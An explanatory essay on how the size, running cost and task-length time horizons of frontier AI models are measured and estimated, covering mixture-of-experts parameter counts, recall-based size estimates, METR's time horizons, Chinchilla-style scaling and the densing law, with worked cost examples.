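# Model size, running cost and task length in frontier AI, and what they mean for productivity

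## What is being measured

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in China, build them. Most are language models, programs that take in text and continue it. People who want to know how fast the technology is moving, or how it might affect the economy, tend to look at three quantities: how large the models are, what they cost to run, and how long a task they can finish unaided, measured in the hours a skilled person would need for it. People often quote one of these as though it were enough to determine another, but each measures something different.

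### Training a model and running it

A language model is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A separate program called a tokenizer splits text into the tokens the model works on, which are often short words or parts of words. Tokenizers differ, so the same page can take more tokens in one model than in another. The newsletter writer Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Prices per token are therefore only roughly comparable between models.

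Training begins with a stage called pretraining. The parameters start as random numbers. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more likely, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. The usual score is the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is the loss with the logarithm undone. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers. Zvi likes the idea but objects that it covers only pretraining and so misses "at least half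 the picture".

Further training adjusts the same parameters so that the model follows instructions and solves problems. The developer then stops changing the parameters and puts the model into use. Running a trained model is called inference. The model computes one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next one. A developer pays for a training run once, but inference costs money for every token the model generates.

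### Total and active parameters

In the simplest design, called dense, every token passes through every parameter. Many of the largest models now use a different one, the mixture of experts. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer of a dense model contains a large block of parameters known as a feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that block with several smaller or equal-sized ones side by side, the experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) writes the rule as

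y = Σ gᵢ(h) · Eᵢ(h), summed over the k experts that the router scores highest.

Here h is the list of numbers representing the token at that point in the calculation, Eᵢ(h) is expert i's output for h, and gᵢ(h) is the weight the router gives that expert. The word "expert" is slightly misleading, since nobody assigns these blocks a subject.

The design gives a model two sizes. Its total parameters are all the numbers it stores, and its active parameters are the ones it uses to produce a single token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes the example of Mixtral 8x7B, an older model with eight experts in each layer, of which two work on any given token. It has 47 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones. Those two figures are enough to recover the rest: if the shared part has s billion parameters and each expert, added up over all layers, has e billion, then s + 8e =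 47 and s + 2e = 13, so e is about 5.7 and s about 1.7. (The guide's own split, 5 billion shared and 5.25 billion per expert, gives the right total but would make 15.5 billion active.)

The amount of calculation per token depends on the active parameter count. Memory depends on the total count, because the router may select any expert at any time and, as *Tying the Loop* (2026) notes, all of them have to stay loaded. The gap between the two counts is much wider in newer models than in Mixtral. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, needs memory for 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, to process each token, according to Huxiu's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大* (2026).

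### Reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model writes out long intermediate work before it answers, whereas earlier chatbots usually began their answers straight away. In that work it may try an approach, check it and start again. Users could already get older models to do something similar by asking them to work step by step, but reasoning models are trained to do it through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. This works best where a program can check the answers, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, names programming and mathematics as the natural targets. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dates the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, to September 2024.

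Reasoning makes both cost and performance harder to measure. The intermediate work consists of tokens, which add to the cost, so a reasoning model can have the same price per token as its predecessor and still cost far more per answer. Many such models can also reason for longer or shorter on request, so a test score is incomplete without the token budget used to achieve it.

A model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, the software that supplies tools and runs the model's steps. The model and scaffold together make an agent. If the job is to fix a bug, for example, the scaffold gives the model a prompt that lists a terminal and a file editor as available tools. The model writes a command to run the program's tests. The scaffold runs the command, adds the error message to the text, and calls the model again. The model then writes a change to the code. This cycle continues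 until the model outputs a message that the job is finished or the agent reaches a limit on tokens or time. Each call includes the history so far, so agents typically read many more tokens than they write.

An agent's test results depend on both the model and its scaffold, the software around the model. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests agents. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff first try a new model on a small development set of tasks, choose a suitable scaffold (METR's own, or a commercial one such as Claude Code or Codex) and fix spurious failures before the real test starts. A poor scaffold can make a good model score badly, and some of an agent's improvement over time may come from a better scaffold.

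### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

Many of the quantities in this field grow exponentially, meaning they multiply by the same factor in each equal period. The usual measure of their pace is the doubling time. A quantity that doubles every d months doubles 12/d times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) annually.

METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for task length over 2019 to 2025, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for METR's chart as it stood before an update in November 2026. Doubling every seven months means 12/7, or 1.71, doublings a year, which multiplies task length by about 3.3 (2^1.71), while doubling every four months means three doublings a year, which multiplies it by 8 (2³). Starting from tasks of one hour, two years of growth lead to tasks of about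 11 hours at the slower pace and 64 hours at the faster one.

Conversely, a yearly growth factor of g corresponds to a doubling time of 12/log₂(g) months. Epoch AI reports that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which it also lists as a doubling every 5.2 months and as 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. If a price falls by a factor of g each year, the same formula gives its halving time. A price that drops to a tenth in a year halves about every 3.6 months.

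On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve looks almost flat at first and then rises steeply, so the early years are unreadable. Most charts of AI progress therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 minute to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that exponential growth appears as a straight line on METR's chart, which uses such an axis. If the line bends upwards, the doubling time is shrinking. A logarithmic axis can also make uncertain estimates look more precise than they are, because an error bar from 5 hours to 50 is only as tall as the step from 1 minute to 10.

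### How size, cost and task length connect

A model's size affects how much each token costs to produce. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about model scaling on the forum LessWrong, attributes most of that cost to the active parameters and the stored context, which is the text so far that the model has to keep available. He says total parameters matter less. The cost of a job then depends on how many tokens it takes. Whether the job is worth giving to an AI agent depends on how long it would take a person and how often the agent gets it right.

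Suppose a programming job takes a person four hours. METR assumed $150 an hour for skilled labour when it compared the costs of agents and people, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, so the person costs $600. Suppose an agent reads 5 million tokens and writes 200,000 in one attempt at the same job. The forum post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* implies that Mythos 5, a very large Anthropic model, costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. The attempt then costs $50 + $10 = $60, and half an hour of checking by a person adds $75. If the result is bad, the person still has to do the job.

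With a 50% chance of success, the expected cost is $135 + 0.5 × $600 = $435, and the agent saves money. With a 20% chance, it is $615, and the agent loses money. The break-even success rate is 135/600, or 22.5%. A smaller model at a tenth of the price per token would cost $6 per attempt, or $81 with the check. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, the expected cost is $621, compared with $600 without AI. Checking time matters more than the price of tokens. If the check took two hours instead of half an hour, the large model would need a 60% success rate to break even. The token counts and success rates are illustrative.

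Published model sizes are climbing again in late 2026. Xataka's *Las empresas chinas lleva la delantera en modelos "pequeños" de IA* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters, compared with 671 billion for the earlier DeepSeek-V3. Spending on inference is rising among the heaviest users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. Task length is still growing exponentially for some kinds of work, according to Newsroom America's report on METR's November update, though models do worse on tasks that call for judgment than on coding.

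### Who does the measuring

METR is the main source on task length. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent is expected to complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR had about 30 staff in April 2026, was funded mainly by private philanthropy, and took free computing credits but no money from the major AI companies. It can pay skilled people to attempt its tasks and run any model it has access to, but it cannot keep up with every release. METR warns on its own page against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

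METR also worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, where it had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to redact, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning behind METR's published conclusions on trust. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that companies still decide whether to grant this kind of access.

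Epoch AI covers size and cost, as well as ability in a broader sense. Its database lists more than 3,200 systems with their parameters, training computation and cost. It also gathers test scores from developers and third parties, runs its own tests, and combines the results into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes only models with at least four benchmark scores. The index uses an additive scale, so its growth is measured in points per year and has no doubling time. Epoch mostly works without inside access to developers, so it has to estimate some model sizes. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, do not publish parameter counts for their recent models. Alan Thompson, who keeps a public table of model sizes, cites an Epoch estimate of about 200 billion parameters for o1 that could be off by a factor of two.

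University researchers can rework what others release, such as the analysis code and raw data that METR posts. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) recomputed the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. On the new curve, getting from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than getting from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold steps and look the same size on a logarithmic chart.

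AI laboratories can see almost everything about their own models and decide what to release. OpenAI's report uses records of its researchers' daily work that no outsider could collect, including how often agents succeed on tasks of a given length and how much they spend. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, credits OpenAI with the most detailed disclosure so far, sees Google starting to follow, and criticises Anthropic for holding back. Such data have the advantage of coming from real work, but the task lengths in OpenAI's figures are estimates, whereas METR has timed people on most of its tasks. Outsiders also cannot reproduce OpenAI's figures.

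## How large the most capable models are

Some developers publish the size of their models, and anyone can download an open-weight model and count its parameters. The figures for the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are outside estimates, which range from careful analysis to little more than rumor. These estimates suggest that flagship models grew rapidly until early 2023, were much smaller for about two years, and became larger again in 2026.

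### From GPT-1 to GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3, released two years later, had 175 billion; both were dense models. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimates its total at 1.8 trillion parameters. GPT-4 was the first model whose parameter count OpenAI withheld, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. Most observers believe it was a mixture of experts, in which case its active parameter count was far lower than its total.

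Growth had slowed even before GPT-4. Parameter counts grew about 1,500-fold in the two years from GPT-1 to GPT-3, doubling every 2.3 months. They then grew about tenfold in the two years and nine months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, doubling every ten months. At the slower pace, the largest models would have reached about 8 trillion parameters by December 2024, which Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, rounded up to nearly 10 trillion, but no model of that size appeared. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had hinted at this in April 2023, when he compared the race for parameters to the earlier race for faster processor clock speeds, which chipmakers eventually gave up.

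### The shrinkage after GPT-4

Erdil estimated that the leading models of late 2024 were about a tenth of GPT-4's size, and that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion total parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

His firmest evidence came from open-weight models. Two dense models, Mistral Large 2 with 123 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, scored higher than the original GPT-4 on an index that the company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. So by 2024 a developer could match GPT-4 with a much smaller model, whether or not OpenAI and Anthropic had done so.

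For the closed models, Erdil relied on speed and price. To produce a token, the chips have to read the active parameters from memory. If a group of chips can read 10 terabytes a second and each parameter takes up one byte, a model with 50 billion active parameters needs at least 5 milliseconds per token, so one user gets at most 200 tokens a second. With 400 billion active parameters, the limit is 25. Providers handle many users' requests in one batch, so a single read serves all of them. Bigger batches make each token cheaper but slow down each user, which is why Erdil looked at speed and price together.

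Erdil estimated the sizes of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their speed and price. He used an Epoch AI model of serving costs, with Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour, to work out how fast and how cheaply a provider could run scaled-down versions of GPT-4. OpenAI served GPT-4 Turbo at up to about 55 tokens a second for $30 per million output tokens, and GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10. GPT-4o's figures suggested a model about an eighth the size of GPT-4, or roughly 200 billion parameters, though he warned that this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran at about 60 tokens a second for $15. A very well-optimised provider might have served the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without making a profit, but Erdil assumed that Anthropic was charging well above cost, so he guessed that Sonnet was smaller than GPT-4.

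The factor of two may be optimistic for total parameters. Erdil's estimate scales down GPT-4 as a whole, which keeps the ratio of total to active parameters fixed. If GPT-4o used a smaller share of its parameters per token than GPT-4 did, it could have a much larger total and still run at the same speed.

Hardware differences can also cause errors when estimating a model's size from its speed. In the forum discussion *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, one participant notes that Claude Opus 4.5 writes faster than Opus 4.0 and infers that it is a significantly smaller model. Another thinks Opus 4.0 was slow because Anthropic had designed it for Trainium 2 Ultra machines and did not yet have enough of them. We can't tell from the speeds alone which participant is right.

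One of Erdil's explanations for the shrinkage was a change in what researchers believed about training. The computing power a training run needs is roughly proportional to active parameters times training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing power can increase one only by reducing the other. An influential 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues favoured large models trained on relatively little text. The "Chinchilla" paper by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) recommended far more text per parameter, and developers who followed it trained smaller models with the same computing power.

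Demand also favoured smaller models. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, developers suddenly had to serve far more users than they had planned for. Inference took a larger share of their spending, so it became worthwhile to train a small model for longer than Chinchilla recommends, or to distil a large model into a small one. Erdil thought that both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled models. Reasoning strengthened the case for small models, because a model that writes ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees needs to write quickly and cheaply. Developers had also begun to use computing power to generate better training text, which raises the cost of training without enlarging the model.

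OpenAI released a bigger model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025, to general disappointment. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes that OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. For GPT-5, released that summer, OpenAI seems to have gone back to a smaller model and put more effort into the training that follows pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* attributes the choice to time pressure. That later training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large new model, and OpenAI's competitors were catching up.

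### Estimating total size from memory and recall

Speed mostly reflects active parameters, so to estimate the total, outsiders can use the memory of the machines that run the model. Suppose a machine has 6 terabytes of memory and the provider keeps half free for the text of users' requests. The other half can hold 3 trillion parameters at one byte each, or 6 trillion if the provider compresses them to half a byte. These figures are only upper limits on what is practical. A participant in the same forum discussion estimated from the growth of chip memory that the largest models would have about 10 trillion total parameters in 2026 and 240 trillion in 2028.

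A more direct approach is to test what a model knows. Nobody can work out the founding year of an obscure museum by reasoning, so a model that gives it without looking it up has probably stored it. Each parameter can store only a few bits, so storing more such facts takes more parameters. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity and put them to 93 open-weight models of known size. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters (67% of the variation against 41%). *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports the same kind of relationship across 28 models, with total parameters accounting for 71% of the variation. In its dense-model comparison,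 Llama models recalled more than their size predicted, while Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models recalled less, so training data or methods matter too.

Li's fitted line is

score = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242,

where N is the total parameter count in billions. (The 0.242 comes from working backwards from his published estimates.) OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% correctly. Then log₁₀(N) = (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 = 3.67, and N is about 4,700 billion, or 4.7 trillion. Li's 90% interval stretches by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, from 1.5 to 15 trillion. The estimate is this loose because the line is so shallow at the top: one extra percentage point on the test raises it by 16%, and five points double it.

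Li checked the method by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, and 72% of the predictions fell within a factor of two. Some were far off, such as about 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion, and 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. GPT-5.5's size is harder to estimate than any of these, because it scores higher than a typical model the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro, the largest in the calibration set at 1.6 trillion parameters.

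The 4.7 trillion estimate for GPT-5.5 is also a revised figure. Li's first version, which spread quickly on social media, put the model at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two researchers who post under forum names, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), reran the analysis in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* and found two problems. Li's code raised negative scores on each grade of difficulty to zero, although his paper said it did not, which inflated the scores of small models that guessed a lot. They also judged 131 questions to be ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, with an interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Li replied that the method could not yet reliably size closed models, and he later dropped the penalty for wrong answers that had made negative scores possible. The three estimates differ mostly because of decisions about scoring.

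*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it remembers famous texts, rather than from its answers to trivia questions. Nikolić gives a model between 4 and 24 words from a text such as *Alice in Wonderland* or the US Constitution and asks for the next word. Larger models have memorised more of these texts. He calibrated the method on 19 dense models and used it only to set lower bounds, partly by halving his estimates. For 16 mixture-of-experts models of known size, the bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of the true total. His lower bounds for closed models include 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4.

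The two recall methods can give very different estimates. Li puts GPT-4.1 at 2.2 trillion parameters, eighteen times Nikolić's estimate of 122 billion before halving. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4.1 almost never declines to answer. When it fails one of Li's hard questions, it gives a wrong answer 98 to 99% of the time, and Li's scoring penalizes a wrong answer no more than a declined one. Anthropic's models often decline. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions in one of the hard grades and scored 51.1% overall, which corresponds to about 50 billion parameters on Li's line, whereas Nikolić's lower bound for it is 405 billion. Li treats his figures for models that often decline as lower bounds.

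These tests also provide evidence of how much models shrank after GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 68.6% on Li's questions and GPT-4o scored 65.4%, which suggests that GPT-4o was about 60% of GPT-4's size, well above Erdil's estimate of one eighth. Nikolić's unhalved estimate for GPT-4o, 139 billion parameters, is much closer to Erdil's. It seems fairly certain that active parameters fell, given how much faster and cheaper GPT-4o was. Total parameters could have fallen by anywhere from a modest amount to tenfold.

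### Published sizes in 2026

The sizes of open-weight models are better documented. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, had 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*. The French model Mistral Large 3 had 675 billion total and 41 billion active, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). DeepSeek V4-Pro raised the total to 1.6 trillion in April 2026. Kimi K3 followed in July with 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The company's launch announcement, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), describes it as the first open model to reach that size.

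| Model | Year | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 | 175 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 | 405 | 100% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2025 | 675 | 41 | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | 3.7% |

Kimi K3 has sixteen times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses about 40% fewer per token. Whether models have grown since 2020 therefore depends on whether one counts all parameters or only the active ones, meaning those used for each token. Both counts have risen over the past year, with the total growing 2.8-fold from Kimi K2 to K3 and the active count 3.25-fold.

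Moonshot's researchers argue that open models had been improving through better reinforcement learning while staying near 1 trillion parameters, and that these gains would eventually reach a limit, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. They made Kimi K3 larger for that reason. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November, has about the same total and active parameter counts, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* describes another new open-weight mixture of experts, which has 1 trillion parameters in total according to The Next Web's October 2026 report, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

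Kimi K3 also provided a small test of outside estimates. Before Moonshot released the weights, *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* put the active count at 50 billion parameters, less than half the true figure. The estimate was wrong even though the article had the right total and the right routing, 16 of 896 experts for each token. Since 2.8 trillion × 16/896 is exactly 50 billion, the estimate probably assumed that all the parameters were in the experts. The published counts imply that each token also uses about 55 billion parameters outside the experts.

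### Closed models in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also appear to have gone back to larger models, though the evidence for how large is much weaker.

The best evidence comes from OpenAI's own statements, which contain no parameter counts. In the spring its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud as "a new pre-train" and spoke of "big model smell", the feeling that a larger model needs less explanation of what a user means. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* quotes him and places Spud and Anthropic's Mythos in a new, larger class of models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch page, credits the model partly to bold decisions in pretraining. Brockman also said that Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. That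 suggests a very large amount of computing power, but OpenAI could have used it for more training text or more reinforcement learning as well as for more parameters.

Li estimates from recall that Claude Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion, compared with 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5. Comparisons between one company's models are a little safer than the absolute figures. Without extended reasoning, the GPT-5 models up to 5.4 all scored between 68% and 76% on Li's questions, clearly below GPT-5.5's 82.6%. Li interprets the higher score as a real increase in size, though a change in how readily the model declines to answer could account for some of the difference.

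The best-known figure for GPT-6 Astra, 10 trillion parameters, is a rumour. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6! Rumored to Have 10 Trillion Parameters, Forced August Release* (2026) traces it to an account on X called ChrisGPT. The figure matches the forum estimate based on chip memory, but that estimate is of what developers could run in 2026, so it can't confirm the size of any particular model. The largest closed models probably have several trillion total parameters, given that Moonshot has already released a model with 2.8 trillion. Ten trillion is possible. There is no comparable evidence on how many active parameters the largest closed models have.

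### How the forecasts have held up

Erdil expected models to stop shrinking. He argued that the switch to Chinchilla scaling could happen only once, and that demand for inference was unlikely to jump again as suddenly as it had after GPT-4. Better chips would also favour larger models, since a small model gains less from extra reasoning once the budget is large. He gave about 80% odds that most next-generation models, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4.

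Erdil was right about the direction but seems to have been wrong about the timing. Kimi K2, Mistral Large 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, at 400 billion parameters, were all well below the 1.8 trillion estimated for GPT-4. It is unclear whether GPT-5 is larger than GPT-4, because Li's estimate of 2 trillion has an interval from 0.6 to 6.3 trillion. The first open model clearly larger than GPT-4 is Kimi K3, which came about a year later than he predicted.

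Erdil also gave about 60% odds that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation. If the largest models of 2025 had around 2 trillion parameters, tenfold growth would bring them to 20 trillion by 2028, far below the forum projection of 240 trillion for that year. His argument against such sizes was economic. He calculated that a model of 100 trillion parameters, running on 2024 hardware, would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens and produce only 10 to 20 tokens a second. At that price it would compete with human labour, and he expected models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that did more reasoning to be better value.

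*Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026), by the research firm Omdia, reports much slower growth. It estimates that parameter counts in frontier models have grown around 5% a year since 2021, or about 28% over five years, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. By comparison, total parameters grew sixteenfold from GPT-3 to Kimi K3 in about six years, or 58% a year. From GPT-4 to Kimi K3, growth was about 14% a year. Omdia published in May, when the largest open model in the table, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was still slightly smaller than GPT-4's estimated size.

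A growth rate near 5% a year is possible if the starting point in 2021 was already in the trillions. Google's Switch Transformer, a research model from that year, had 1.6 trillion total parameters in a very sparse mixture of experts, and 5% annual growth from there gives 2 trillion in 2026. But it was never among the most capable models. The published count of active parameters fell over a longer period, from GPT-3's 175 billion to Kimi K3's 104 billion. Omdia is right that growth slowed sharply after the early years, but its 5% depends on the choice of starting model, and a single average doesn't show the fall after GPT-4 or the recent rise.

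Omdia links the slowdown largely to agents, which get some of their performance from running tools on cheap ordinary processors instead of from a larger model. That may have helped keep models small more recently. But models were already getting smaller in 2023, and Erdil's account of rising inference demand and longer training better explains the start of that shrinkage.

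## How small a model can be at a given level of ability

While the largest models have been growing again, the smallest model that can reach a given score on a test has been shrinking. The AI Index, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the best-known example. In 2022, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini could do so with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction.

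The starting point looks too high, though. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a score of 67.5% for Chinchilla, also from 2022, which had 70 billion parameters. Measured from Chinchilla, the reduction is about 18-fold, still a lot for two years.

The two trends are compatible because better training methods raise scores at every size. A developer can use the improvement to match last year's score with a smaller model or reach a higher score with a large one, and most developers do both. Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025), citing the same AI Index, reports that notable models were still getting bigger on average.

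### The same trend on harder tests

MMLU is now too easy to tell good models apart. GPQA Diamond is a harder test, made up of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing gets 25%. A list that Epoch AI compiled in August 2025 shows how quickly the size needed for about 60% fell that year:

| Model | Date | Parameters (billions) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (Qwen 32B) | January 2025 | 33 | 62% |
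| EXAONE Deep 7.8B | March 2025 | 7.8 | 63% |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 (Qwen3 8B) | May 2025 | 8.2 | 61% |
| Hunyuan 4B | August 2025 | 4.2 | 61% |

I trust the comparison between the two DeepSeek models most, because they also score the same on MMLU-Pro (74%), a harder version of MMLU, and almost the same on Artificial Analysis's index (41 and 42). Between these two models, size fell fourfold in four months.

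Other comparisons are weaker than they look. On the same list, GPT-4 scored 31% in June 2023, and Phi-3 Medium, with 14 billion parameters, scored 33% ten months later. If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, Phi-3 Medium was almost 130 times smaller, but neither model did much better than guessing. Phi-3 Medium was also well behind GPT-4 on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Google's Gemma 2 27B was the first small model on the list to pass GPT-4 on LMArena, in June 2024.

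Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a newer example, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with about one-ninetieth as many parameters as xAI's Grok 4. The report calls their results comparable on several tests, including AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for high-school students. But its chart shows OLMo 3 scoring 78.1% and Grok 4 scoring 92.7%, so the smaller model got three times as many answers wrong.

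### Why developers train small models on so much text

A model can be smaller at a given score partly because it has trained on more text. To process one token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations for N parameters. Training takes about 4N more per token, because the program also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. If a developer trains on D tokens and users later read and write T tokens, the total is

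operations = 6ND + 2NT.

In a mixture-of-experts model, N is the active parameter count.

The developer can reach the same loss with different combinations of N and D. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the loss that remains however large the model and however much text it gets. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks with more text, so extra text can make up for a smaller model. If nobody ever uses the model, the cheapest combination is the one Chinchilla recommends. But each served token costs 2N operations regardless of D, so heavy use favours a smaller N and a larger D.

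Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculated the best combination for different levels of use. For a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens, they recommend 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times as much training text, which saves 28% of the total. That saving implies about 1.6 trillion training tokens for the larger model, which gives these figures:

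| Operations | 30 billion parameters, 1.6 trillion training tokens | 13.6 billion parameters, 4.5 trillion training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training (6ND) | 2.9 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Serving 10 trillion tokens (2NT) | 6.0 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| Total | 8.9 × 10²³ | 6.4 × 10²³ |

The smaller model takes 0.8 × 10²³ more operations to train but saves 2 × 16.4 billion operations on every token it serves, so the savings match the extra training after about 2.5 trillion tokens. A developer has to guess demand in advance, but reasoning models and agents use so many tokens that a popular model should pass that point easily.

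This only works if small models keep learning from more text. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of up to 6 billion parameters on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling across that range, but at the extremes it fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary training runs would predict. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models (as of August 2025) were trained on 20 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text per parameter.

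### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how fast the required size is falling. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective size / actual size,

where the effective size is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need for the same score. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model, its density is 3.

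To find effective sizes, the researchers trained six small reference models, the largest with 0.8 billion parameters, and fitted a formula for loss similar to the one above. They then used larger, fully trained models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a test score. Running the two steps backwards converts any model's score into a loss, and that loss into an effective size. For most models people use, this means extrapolating far beyond the largest reference model.

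They applied the method to 29 open base models (models that have only been pretrained), using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Meta's Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, and by 2024 the best models had reached about 3. The logarithm of the highest density rose by about 0.0073 a day, so density doubled every ln 2 / 0.0073 = 95 days, or a little over three months. A later version, covering 51 models up to April 2025, puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law", revealing inherent trends in efficient development*. At that pace, the model size needed for a given score falls to about one-eleventh each year.

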